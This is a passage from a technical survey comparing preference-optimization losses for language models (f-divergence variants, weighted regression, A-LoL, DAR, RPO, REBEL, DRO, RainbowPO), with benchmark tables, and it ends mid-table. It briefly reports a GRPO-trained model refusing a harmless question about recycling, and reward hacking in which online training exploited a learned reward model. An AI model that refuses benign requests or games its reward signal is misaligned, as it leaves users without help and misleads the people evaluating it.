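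Haldar and colleagues prove that the loss estimates a divergence between the two sides, but the sides never overlap. Any f-divergence between them is therefore always at its maximum and does not measure how good the policy is. A more useful result describes the policy after each idealized round of training. With a suitable link, f-GRPO leaves probability only on answers that scored above the previous policy's average, and repeated rounds converge on the highest reward. GRPO's policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(advantage/β), which keeps some probability on below-average answers. The proof assumes infinitely large groups and full optimization in every round.

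The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and three training datasets, for a total of six settings. In each setting, the paper ranked six divergences, GRPO and the untrained model on five benchmarks. The Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger versions had better average ranks than GRPO in all six settings, and the other divergences did in four or five. The gains in accuracy were often small. For the smaller model trained on the LIMR dataset, the Pearson chi-squared version raised accuracy from 60.6% to 61.7% on MATH500 and from 8.5% to 10.4% on the 2024 AIME competition, which has only 30 problems.

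The same paper's safety experiments trained general Qwen2.5 models on examples of compliance and refusal. GRPO and f-GRPO used a learned reward model, and a hybrid called f-HAL averaged the FDO and f-GRPO losses. Each score below averages robustness (including resistance to attacks) and general ability.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.7 | 30.3 |
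| KTO | 47.4 | 35.0 |
| BCO | 53.6 | 44.3 |
| FDO, total variation | 58.5 | 45.1 |
| FDO, Jensen-Shannon | 53.0 | 47.3 |
| FDO, f(u) = u log u | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| FDO, f(u) = −log u | 63.9 | 57.1 |
| FDO, Pearson chi-squared | 66.1 | 46.9 |
| f-HAL, six divergences | 53.3 to 66.3 | 41.2 to 55.4 |
| GRPO | 38.2 | 16.8 |
| f-GRPO, six divergences | 37.0 to 54.6 | 26.8 to 35.0 |

These results contradict the 2025 argument for KL. The KL version, f(u) = u log u, had the lowest score of the six FDO losses at both sizes. In the larger model, it also separated the internal representations of safe and harmful prompts the least. The loss formulas suggest a reason. With f(u) = u log u, the gradient on a rejected response shrinks exponentially as its implicit reward falls, whereas with f(u) = −log u it stays constant.

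The divergence alone does not predict performance. BCO and the Jensen-Shannon version scored within 3 points of each other, as the theory suggests. But KTO and the total-variation version scored 10 to 11 points apart, even though their losses differ only by a scale factor, a constant and KTO's reference point.

The hybrid scored far above GRPO at both sizes, which supports the claim that preference data limit exploitation of a flawed reward model. In one example, the smaller GRPO model refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint, while the hybrid answered. However, the best FDO loss beat every hybrid at 1.5 billion parameters.

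### What the function means in each framework

The table includes GPO for comparison. "Data fit" means the loss that compares reward differences with the raters' choices.

| Framework | Role of the function | Choice that gives DPO | What stays fixed when it changes | Prediction about variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Scores the margin | Logistic ℓ | Neither | Losses that stop or reverse the push at large margins regularize more |
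| f-DPO | Penalizes distance from the reference model | u log u | Data fit | Forward KL keeps more variety but fits preferences less strongly |
| f-PO with rewards | Measures distance from the target policy | None exactly; −log u gives DPO with soft labels | Optimum | −log u covers the target's responses; u log u concentrates on the best |
| f-PO with labels | Measures distance from a smoothed label | −log u, as ε goes to 0 | Neither | As with rewards, but the best margin also depends on ε |
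| BPO | Measures the error in a preference ratio | ½[R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)] | Optimum | Variants differ only in how they weight pairs |
| FDO | Measures the difference between chosen and rejected responses | None | Neither | Divergences more sensitive to large separations suit safety training |
| f-GRPO | Measures the difference between above- and below-average answers | None | Optimum, given a suitable link | All variants reach the highest reward, by different paths |

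## Weighting supervised training by reward or advantage

Weighted regression, like f-PO, aims for RLHF's optimal policy, but it trains with the ordinary supervised loss, −log π_θ(y|x), multiplied by a weight for each response. The weight rises with the response's reward, so the method needs a score for every response instead of a comparison between two. A separate reward model usually supplies the scores, so weighted regression keeps RLHF's reward-modeling stage and drops only the reinforcement learning.

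### From the optimal policy to a weighted loss

RLHF minimizes KL(π_θ ‖ π_r), where π_r is the optimal policy. Weighted regression reverses the divergence:

KL(π_r ‖ π_θ) = E[log π_r(y|x)] − E[log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from π_r.

The first term does not depend on the policy's weights, so training only has to raise the second average. Nobody can sample from π_r directly, but its formula gives its ratio to the reference model, exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Using this ratio as a weight turns an average over π_r into an average over the reference model's responses:

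L = −E[ exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x) · log π_θ(y|x) ], with y drawn from π_ref.

*RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the loss in this form for language models. As in f-PO, the direction of the divergence does not change the optimum of a fully flexible policy.

At β = 1, f-PO with f(u) = −log u starts from the same forward divergence but normalizes over the sampled responses, so raising one response's share means lowering another's. Weighted regression uses the policy's own probabilities, which sum to one over all possible text, so raising the probability of one sampled response need not lower that of another.

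### Reward-weighted regression

The method comes from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) sought a way for robot arms to learn motor commands without a model of their own mechanics. Their algorithm alternates between computing a weight for each action tried so far and fitting the policy to the weighted actions by maximum likelihood. The method is called "regression" because their policy was a normal distribution whose mean was linear in features of the robot's state, which made the fitting step weighted least squares.

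The weights must be positive, so Peters and Schaal used an exponential, τ·exp(−τr). Because of the minus sign, r is a cost here, and τ corresponds to 1/β. The algorithm adjusts τ to equal the inverse of the weighted average cost, which made learning four times as fast as a fixed τ in a one-dimensional example. After about two hours of training, a simulated arm with three joints learned nearly the same commands as the analytical solution.

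Repeating the procedure on fresh samples from the updated policy changes the target. Each round multiplies the current policy by exp(r/β), so after k exact rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(kr/β). Four rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.25, and the pull towards the original reference model weakens with each round. The target does not change when the procedure is repeated on a fixed dataset, because the responses being reweighted stay the same.

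### What a baseline changes

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, replaced the reward in the exponent with the advantage,

A(x,y) = r(x,y) − V(x),

where V(x), the baseline, is the average reward that the policy behind the data earns on the prompt. The weight becomes exp(A(x,y)/β), which equals exp(r(x,y)/β) · exp(−V(x)/β).

The second factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so the baseline changes how much each prompt counts but not the relative weights of its responses. Suppose the responses to one prompt have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and those to an easier prompt have rewards of 5, 6 and 7. At β = 1, the easier prompt gets 148 times as much total weight under reward weighting. Under advantage weighting, the responses to each prompt have weights of 0.37, 1 and 2.72, so both prompts count equally.

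The mean is an imperfect correction when rewards vary more on some prompts than on others. A third prompt with rewards of 0, 0 and 6 would still get 13 times the total weight of the first. Dividing each prompt's weights by their sum, which estimates the effect of Z(x), removes the imbalance. The factor exp(−V(x)/β) then cancels, so the weights are the same whether the exponent contains the reward or the advantage.

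If a policy could fit every prompt perfectly, the relative weights of the prompts would not affect it. In a real network, prompts share parameters, so fitting one better can mean fitting another worse, and the examples with the largest weights dominate each batch's update. On simulated control tasks, Peng and colleagues found that the two most important parts of their algorithm were the baseline and the reuse of data from earlier policies. On a task in which a two-legged "cheetah" learns to run, reward-weighted regression reached an average return of 1,400, while the full advantage-weighted method reached 9,136. They also capped the weights, because a few very large ones could make the gradient explode.

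### Small β and the best-sample limit

The table shows the normalized weights of three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The last column shows the effective number of samples, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Effective samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
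| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

With a very large β, the method is plain supervised fine-tuning. At β = 0.25, it is close to best-sample filtering, which keeps only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. RAFT, which *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) discusses alongside iterative DPO, also trains only on the highest-reward response. The method approaches best-sample filtering only if the weights are normalized per prompt. Otherwise, as β shrinks, nearly all the weight eventually goes to the few best scores in the whole dataset, and most prompts contribute almost nothing to training.

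Larger sets lose effective samples faster. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the effective share of a large sample is exp(−s²/β²), which is 37% when β equals s and 1.8% when β is half s. With a β of 0.1, the usual DPO setting, a response would get 22,000 times the weight of one whose reward is 1 lower.

Sampling also caps how far the policy can move, whereas DPO has no such cap. With three responses per prompt, the best response's share of the training signal can at most triple, from a third to one, however small β is.

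### Training only on what the data contain

Every weight is positive, so the loss never directly lowers a response's probability. A bad response becomes less likely only because other responses gain probability and the total must stay at one. Later sections compare how fast this happens with how fast pairwise losses lower a response's probability directly.

In the worked pair, the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.04 for the rejected one. If their rewards differ by 1 and β is 1, the normalized weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A fully flexible policy trained to the minimum on this pair alone would adopt these weights as its probabilities. The rejected response would become nearly seven times as likely as before, and the probability of all other text would fall from 0.94 to 0. DPO, by contrast, would leave the total probability of other text undetermined.

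Real training stops long before such an extreme, but the example also shows a second problem. The regressed policy favours the chosen response by 2.7 to 1, whereas RLHF's optimal policy favours it by only 1.36 to 1, because the reference model gives the chosen response half the probability of the other. The derivation assumed samples from π_ref, and a dataset with one copy of each response does not match the reference model's proportions. On data from another distribution μ, the loss's target is proportional to μ · exp(r/β), which keeps the policy close to μ instead of π_ref. Recovering π_r as the target requires multiplying each weight by π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x), but μ is rarely known for public datasets.

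Weighted regression can only redistribute probability among responses in the data, so unless training keeps collecting new responses, it can't reinforce a missing one, however high its reward would have been. Peng and colleagues consider this an advantage when the data are fixed, because the policy never learns to choose actions whose value is only a guess. χPO penalizes large ratios for a similar reason.

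### A-LoL

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, brought advantage weighting to language models with advantage-leftover lunch (A-LoL). They started from the gradient of the expected reward and not from the KL-regularized optimum. Rewriting that gradient as an average over the reference model's responses, and replacing the reward with the advantage, gives an update in the direction

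E[ A(x,y) · π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ].

The advantage enters linearly, without an exponential or a β, so subtracting the baseline changes the relative weights of responses to the same prompt. With a baseline of 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become weights of −1, 0 and 1. A-LoL discards responses with negative advantages, so in this example it trains only on the best response.

A-LoL estimates V(x) with a small network on top of the frozen reference model and uses the dataset's responses in place of samples from that model. It also clips the probability ratio to a narrow range around 1. This bounds the weight, but training keeps raising a response's probability after its ratio reaches the bound, so the algorithm as written has no finite stopping point. A-LoL also samples responses in proportion to their advantage and then weights them by advantage again, so the effective weight is the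 advantage squared.

A variant sets the ratio to 1, which leaves a weighted supervised loss. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) justifies linear weights in this loss by showing that training with them maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound follows from the inequality t ≥ 1 + log t, where t is the probability ratio. It holds only for non-negative rewards and is tight only while the policy equals the one that produced the data.

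Baheti and colleagues compared the methods on the helpful and harmless dialogues, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and three random seeds. The reward-based methods trained only on the chosen responses, and A-LoL dropped about a third of those. They scored the test responses with a different reward model from the one used in training.

| Method | Test reward | Average length | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
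| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.9 | 43 | 0.336 |
| Weighted by reward | 54.8 | 43 | 0.380 |
| A-LoL, ratio set to 1 | 56.4 | 41 | 0.400 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42 | 0.403 |
| A-LoL, ratio per token | 57.6 | 40 | 0.464 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 67 | 0.288 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 17 | 0.381 |

Most of A-LoL's gain over supervised fine-tuning came from weighting and filtering, and the probability ratio added about one point. DPO earned the highest reward, but its answers were much longer and more repetitive. GPT-4 judged A-LoL's answers more helpful than the dataset's chosen responses 54% of the time, compared with 41% for DPO. Human raters also favored A-LoL on helpfulness, but by a smaller margin, 54% to 48%. They gave DPO more wins on safety, though that result is based on fewer than 50 comparisons per method.

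In a second experiment, Baheti and colleagues tested noisy data by training a small dialogue model on Reddit replies. They scored it on the sum of five measures, including fluency, safety and engagement. Training with A-LoL on heavily downvoted replies gave a score of 3.14, compared with 3.15 for upvoted replies. The filter had removed 48% of the downvoted replies and 36% of the upvoted ones. Weighting can evidently work on a poor dataset if the dataset contains enough good responses.

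### Comparisons with pairwise losses in 2025

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, moved the method online. Direct advantage regression (DAR) repeatedly samples responses from the current policy π_t, scores them and trains on them. It penalizes distance from both π_ref, with coefficient α, and π_t, with coefficient β. The weight is

(π_ref(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^(α/(α+β)) · exp(A(x,y)/(α+β)).

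The first factor corrects for the source of the data, which is possible here because π_t is known. It also stops repeated rounds from weakening the pull towards the reference model.

In the main experiment, Qwen2-7B learned from the judgments of a 72-billion-parameter model. The pairwise methods received that model's preferences between two responses, except for offline DPO, which used human labels. DAR and best-sample filtering received the model's numerical scores. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained models' responses with the reference model's.

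| Win rate | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| DPO, online | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| IPO, online | 76.3% | 79.7% | 84.9% |
| SLiC, online | 78.3% | 90.9% | 84.0% |
| Best-sample filtering, online | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

DAR came first on all three tasks, but the loss was not the only difference between the methods. DAR used the judge's scores, which agreed with human choices more often than the judge's direct preferences did (75% vs. 71% on summaries and 74% vs. 67% on harmlessness). Filtering used the same scores and matched DAR on summaries, so DAR's 20-point lead over online DPO on that task does not depend on exponential weights. DAR's clearer benefit over filtering was that its summaries were shorter, averaging 250 characters against 409.

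DAR's settings may explain why filtering came so close. DAR rescales advantages to a standard deviation of 1 and caps the weight. In the helpfulness ablations, the best results came with α + β at 0.05 and a cap of 20, so the exponential reaches the cap at an advantage of 0.15. Leaving aside the ratio factor, every response more than 0.15 standard deviations above average gets the same weight, and a response 0.15 standard deviations below average gets 1/400 of that weight. With these settings, DAR is therefore close to keeping only the above-average responses and weighting them equally.

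Du and colleagues compared DPO offline with variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR), which uses the weight exp(r/β)/Z(x). They trained ten Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 8,500 preference examples. On the helpful and harmless test prompts, VAR scored higher than DPO for all ten models when training started from the base model, and for nine when it started from an SFT model. For Llama-3.1-8B, VAR averaged 62.1 and DPO 59.5 from the base model, and 68.3 and 68.0 after SFT. The same reward model supplied VAR's weights and the test scores, which favours VAR.

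Results from other judges were mixed. When training started from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o preferred VAR's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 71% of the time, compared with 49% for DPO's answers. DPO had a slightly higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (8.7% to 8.3%), while VAR scored higher on Arena-Hard (10.8% to 8.6%).

DPO may also have been poorly tuned. Du and colleagues trained both VAR and DPO with learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, while Rafailov and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ when they introduced DPO. On the largest Qwen model, DPO lowered the reward score below that of the untrained base model. In a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B, DPO cut accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 65% to 34%, while VAR raised it to 69%. Du and colleagues attribute such failures to negative weights, which they say let a loss fall without limit as a response's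 probability approaches zero. This can happen with a supervised loss that has a fixed negative weight, but the DPO loss cannot fall below zero.

VAR's estimate of Z(x) raises a further doubt about what the experiments tested. It averages exp(r(x,y′)/β) · π_ref(y′|x) over the eight responses in a batch, most of which answer other prompts. The reference model assigns almost no probability to an answer to a different question, so the response's own term dominates the average. Dividing exp(r/β) by this average cancels the reward and leaves a weight of about 8/π_ref(y|x), which favours unlikely responses regardless of quality. The actual code may soften this, for instance by averaging probabilities over tokens. Sampling eight fresh responses per prompt to estimate Z(x) barely changed the average benchmark score, which was 68.3 compared with 68.4 for the batch estimate. In those benchmark runs,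 VAR trained on the best of four responses to each prompt. The results include no model trained on the same responses with equal weights, so selecting the best responses could by itself explain VAR's lead.

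## Regressing the policy's margin on reward differences

Weighted regression uses rewards to weight each response, and its target depends on which model generated the responses. A related group of methods uses rewards as numerical targets, training the policy's margin between two responses to match the difference in their rewards. The size of that difference therefore matters as well as its sign.

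### From an identity to a squared loss

For RLHF's optimal policy, the scaled margin equals the reward difference, because Z(x) cancels within a pair:

βρ = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l).

DPO inserts this identity into the Bradley-Terry model and fits the recorded choices. If a reward model has already scored both responses, the policy can fit the difference directly:

L = E[ ( βρ − (r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) )² ].

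This loss comes from *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024). The identity holds for every pair of responses, so a fully flexible policy has the same target whichever model generated them, provided the pairs connect all the responses the policy could generate.

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 0.1 above the rejected one in one pair and 3 above it in another. The initial push on each pair is the size of the loss's slope with respect to βρ at a margin of zero. The squared loss includes a factor of ½.

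| | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial push, DPO | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Initial push, squared loss | 0.1 | 3 |
| Best margin, DPO with one label | none | none |
| Best margin, squared loss, β = 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Best margin, squared loss, β = 0.1 | 1 | 30 |

DPO treats the two labels identically and keeps raising both margins. The squared loss sets a different target margin for each pair and reduces the policy's margin if it overshoots the target.

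The difference comes from the labels as much as from the loss. If the rewards are correct and Bradley-Terry holds, 52% of raters would choose the first response in the close pair and 95% would in the other pair. With many labels per pair, DPO would reach the same margins as the regression. With only one label, there is a 48% chance that the close pair's label favors the lower-reward response.

### Reward-aware preference optimization

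Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, generalize the squared loss. Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) minimizes

D[ βρ ‖ η · (r*(x,y_w) − r*(x,y_l)) ],

where r* is the target reward, η rescales it, and D measures the distance between two numbers. NVIDIA, where Sun and colleagues work, had used one version in 2024 to train its Nemotron-4 340B model. For an implicit gap a and a target gap b, they consider two distances:

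- the squared distance, ½(a − b)²;
- the KL divergence from a coin that lands heads with probability σ(b) to one that lands heads with probability σ(a).

For a pair of responses, this KL divergence, which Sun and colleagues call "backward", equals the f-PO loss with f(u) = −log u and targets from a reward model.

Both distances are zero only when a = b, so both lead to an optimal policy proportional to π_ref · exp(ηr*/β). The slope of the squared distance with respect to a is a − b, which is unbounded, while that of the KL distance is σ(a) − σ(b), which stays between −1 and 1. For the pairs with gaps of 0.1 and 3, the KL distance's initial slopes have magnitudes of 0.025 and 0.45.

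Particular choices of distance and target give known losses:

| Method | Distance | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | infinite |
| DPO with smoothed labels | KL | log(c/(1 − c)), where c is the assumed chance that a label is right |
| IPO | squared | ½ for every pair |
| Fisch and colleagues | squared | the reward model's gap |
| SimPO without its target margin | KL, with a length-adjusted score | infinite |

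DPO and IPO match the regression only in algebraic form. If the data contain three responses with A preferred to B, B to C, and A to C, no reward function can assign a gap of ½ to every pair, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. The constant ½ comes from the loss rather than from a reward function, so the guarantee that the policy is optimal for r* does not apply.

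SimPO fits less well than Sun and colleagues suggest. They obtain it by setting its target margin γ to zero and choosing a reference model whose log-probability is proportional to the response's length. They concede that this is not a valid probability distribution, although it is valid for a model that picks every token, including the one that ends the response, with equal probability. The mismatch arises because SimPO divides log π_θ(y|x) by the length, whereas a reference model can only add a term to it. Dividing β by each response's length as well recovers SimPO, but β is then no longer a single coefficient, and a positive γ remains outside the framework.

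### More responses and the link to REINFORCE

RPO also accepts K responses to a prompt. The KL distance then compares two softmax distributions over the K responses, one computed from implicit rewards and the other from target rewards. For each response, the squared version first subtracts the average reward of the other K − 1 responses from that response's reward. The softmax and the subtraction both cancel Z(x).

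If the K responses are fresh samples from the policy, the squared version has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that raises or lowers a response's log-probability according to how its reward, minus a KL penalty, compares with the average for the other samples. The equivalence requires η = 1 and holding the samples fixed when differentiating, as in the half-square estimate of the KL gradient.

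The KL version weights the same samples differently. At the start of training, three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of −1.5, 0 and 1.5 from the squared version and −0.24, −0.09 and 0.33 from the KL version. The KL version pushes down even the response with the average reward, and no weight can exceed 1 in size however large the rewards are.

### What the ablations found

To isolate the training method, Sun and colleagues used the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the ground truth. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, sampled responses to 120,000 user prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored them with the reward model. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response with a random one. They used the same reward model to compare each trained model's responses with those of its SFT model on 1,024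 held-out prompts from the same collection and on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

| Win rate against SFT model | K | 8B, held-out | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, held-out | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 2 | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| SimPO, offline | 2 | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| KTO, offline | 2 | 65.8% | 62.8% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| RPO with KL, offline | 2 | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
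| RPO with KL, offline | 4 | 70.2% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| RPO squared, offline | 2 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| RPO squared, offline | 4 | 60.1% | 63.8% | 76.1% | 73.4% |
| RPO with KL, online | 4 | 78.6% | 77.9% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| RPO squared, online (RLOO) | 4 | 77.9% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| RPO with KL, online, learned reward | 4 | 57.3% | 58.5% | 52.9% | 52.2% |
| RPO squared, online, learned reward | 4 | 57.3% | 56.7% | 52.6% | 53.8% |

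The 8B figures are averages over three runs, with 95% confidence intervals of up to ±3 points. Each 70B figure comes from one run.

DPO, SimPO and the KL version performed about equally well. This is disappointing for reward gaps, because the KL version used the judge's exact scores and still did no better than DPO, which used only their order. Tuning may explain part of the tie. Sun and colleagues tried values of η from 1 to 100, and at η = 100 a gap of 0.1 becomes a target probability of 99.995%, which is almost the same as DPO's target of 100%. The squared version, in which a large η does not erase differences in gap size this way, trailed the other three methods by 3 to 10 points.

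Doubling the number of responses per prompt had no consistent effect either. Sampling fresh responses helped much more, raising win rates by 2 to 18 points over offline training with the same loss and K, although the 70B online runs covered at most 13% of the prompts.

Among the online methods, the KL version beat RLOO by about 7 to 9 points at 70B but by only 1 to 3 at 8B. Several RLOO runs crashed, while none of the KL runs did. The limit on the KL version's weights could explain its stability.

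Win rates from training on fresh responses fell below those of every offline method when Sun and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs. As training went on, the learned reward kept rising while the judge's reward fell, a case of reward hacking. All the offline regressions used the judge's scores, so the experiment does not show how they would perform with a learned reward.

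Repeating the procedure also helped. With the KL version at 70B, three rounds of offline training raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 79.3% to 92.2%, and three online rounds raised it from 85.5% to 93.8%. Each round started from the latest policy and used it as the new reference model, which weakens the constraint to stay close to the original model. The same judge was used for both the rewards and the win rates, so some of these gains could come from exploiting its errors.

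### REBEL: regression in rounds

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, made repetition part of the algorithm. REBEL collects pairs in each round, drawing one response from the current policy π_t and the other from π_t or a fixed dataset. It then minimizes

( β [ log π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x) − log π_θ(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x) ] − (r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) )².

Gao and colleagues write η for 1/β. REBEL's reference model is the previous policy, so β controls the size of each step. As in reward-weighted regression, repeated rounds weaken the pull towards the initial model. In most of the language experiments, REBEL prevents this by subtracting 0.05 · log(π_t(y|x)/π_0(y|x)) from the reward, where π_0 is the initial model. If the rounds converge exactly, they reach the optimum of RLHF with a KL coefficient of 0.05, whatever β is.

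Approximating the log-ratios as linear in the network's weights and solving the resulting least-squares problem gives the natural policy gradient. This older reinforcement learning method measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution. It requires inverting a matrix, which is impractical at the size of a language model. REBEL instead runs ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss.

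Its guarantee is that the best policy from T rounds falls short of any other policy's reward by at most O(√(1/T) + √(Cε)). ε is the regression's average squared error, and C is the largest ratio between the other policy's probability for a response and that of the distribution supplying y′. The regression therefore has to be accurate only on average over its training data, but C can be enormous for text.

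On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 compared each model's output with human-written references on about 600 posts. The results below average three random seeds.

| Win rate | DPO, offline | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.7% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 53.7% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% |

Iterative DPO used the same reward models and sampling scheme as REBEL but kept only the sign of each reward difference, and it finished 7 to 8 points lower. At 2.8 billion parameters, the two ended at nearly the same KL divergence from the SFT model, so REBEL's lead did not come from moving further from that model. But the lead depends on tuning. With η set to 0.7 or 2 instead of 1, REBEL scored 59.9% and 62.5%, slightly below iterative DPO.

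In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues trained DPO and the first round of REBEL on the same pairs, the best and worst of five responses per prompt sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. REBEL had a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (48.3% vs. 44.9%), but the two methods were nearly tied on uncorrected win rate (41.8% vs. 41.6%) and Arena-Hard score (34.5 vs. 34.0). Together with the RPO ablations, this suggests that using the size of the reward gap adds little when the pairs are the same.

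### DRO: one scored response at a time

Pairwise regression shares DPO's insensitivity to absolute probabilities, which Guo and colleagues call likelihood underdetermination. It also needs two responses to each prompt, while users of a deployed model usually rate a single answer. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, address both problems with direct reward optimization (DRO). Without a second response to cancel β log Z(x), DRO learns this term as a function V(x) and minimizes

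½ · E[ ( r(x,y) − V(x) − β log π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )² ].

Richemond and colleagues, who write τ for β, prove that RLHF's optimal policy, paired with V(x) = β log Z(x), is the only global minimizer of their loss if the dataset covers the same responses as the reference model. Training need not enforce any link between V and the policy.

V resembles the baseline of advantage-weighted regression, but replacing it with the average reward gives the wrong answer. For example, if two responses with rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely under the reference model and β = 1, the correct V is 0.62 and the optimal probabilities are 27% and 73%. With V fixed at the average reward of 0.5, zero loss would require probabilities of 30% and 82%, which sum to more than one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the effect of a baseline averages out because the policy generates the responses. Here another model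 may have generated them, so a wrong V biases the policy.

The theorem assumes unlimited data. With finite data and only one response per prompt, a network that can memorize prompts could set V(x) = r(x,y) and bring the loss to zero without changing the policy. DRO therefore depends on V generalizing from similar prompts. The experiments did not fully test this case because they used UltraFeedback, where several responses can share a prompt.

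Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on T5 models, using PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO won 63.4% of direct comparisons at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion. For KTO, they reduced each numerical reward to whether it was above or below the batch average. KTO's best β was 5, the largest of the three values they tried, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap. They included no pairwise baseline, and they acknowledge that using one dataset and small models limits their conclusions.

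After 10,000 training steps, DRO won 76.6% of comparisons with the SFT model when V had its own network, but only 55.5% when V shared the policy's network. In *Reward Alignment Optimization*, Li, Leng and colleagues pursue the same pointwise goal by using a reward model to set exact target probabilities for individual responses.

### Noisy and badly scaled rewards

Regression relies on the size of the reward gap, which is arguably less trustworthy than its sign. Whether an error does more harm to regression or to DPO, which uses only the sign, depends on the pair. If a true gap of 0.1 is estimated as −0.2, DPO gets a reversed label and pushes the pair in the wrong direction at full strength, while the regression target at β = 1 is a margin of only −0.2. If a true gap of 3 is estimated as 6, the label does not change, but the regression target becomes a 400-fold increase in the odds instead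 of a 20-fold one. Training on many pairs can average out random errors, but not systematic ones such as a bias toward long answers.

Using the KL distance is one way to limit the effect of large reward errors. If a reward difference of 3 is estimated as 6, the initial gradient on the margin rises only from 0.45 to 0.50, whereas it doubles under the squared distance. Sun and colleagues compare the softmax to GRPO's reward normalization. Their runs with a learned reward showed that the KL distance does not correct a reward model that is consistently wrong in one direction. They recommend online training only with a strong reward model or a verifier, and otherwise repeated offline training on new human labels.

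The scale of the rewards is a separate problem, because multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the target as dividing β by 10. Richemond and colleagues rescale rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset, but the spread of rewards can still differ from prompt to prompt.

Gao and colleagues use raw scores and adjust η. They report that η = 1 worked best in all their experiments, but their settings for the Llama-3 comparison with DPO list η = 1,000,000 in the first round, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third. In the first round, a reward gap of 0.01 requires a margin of 10,000, which no realistic training run approaches. The βρ term hardly affects the gradient, so the loss pushes each pair apart in proportion to its reward gap. That comparison therefore tested a way of weighting pairs rather than regression to a target.

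*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) uses such weighting explicitly, multiplying a pairwise preference loss by the normalized reward gap. In combinatorial optimization, a program can compute the exact reward of every solution, so noise is not a concern. The weight affects how fast the policy separates a pair but, unlike a regression target, does not set the margin at which it should stop.

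*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) removes the scale by replacing a response's reward with its quantile among the reference model's responses to the same prompt. If rewards have no ties, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z(x) equals β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. Pointwise regression then needs neither a second response nor a learned V. However, estimating the quantile from a finite number of sampled responses adds noise. The transformation also discards the distances between rewards, so the best of 100 responses gets the same target whether its reward is 0.1 or 3 higher than the next one.

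## Splitting the variants into separable components

The frameworks so far vary one function and keep the rest of the loss fixed, but published variants usually change more than one part. SimPO, for example, divides log-probabilities by response length, drops the reference model and adds a target margin, so comparing it with DPO cannot show which changes mattered. Component frameworks treat each variant as DPO plus a list of modifications that experimenters can switch on separately.

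*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) compared the losses of more than ten methods and sorted the differences into seven components. The idea came from Rainbow, a 2018 study that combined several improvements to Deep Q-Networks, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Component | Change to DPO | Earlier methods with it | Decision in RainbowPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | Divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens | ORPO, SimPO | Added |
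| Link function | Replaces the logistic ℓ | IPO, SLiC | Kept logistic |
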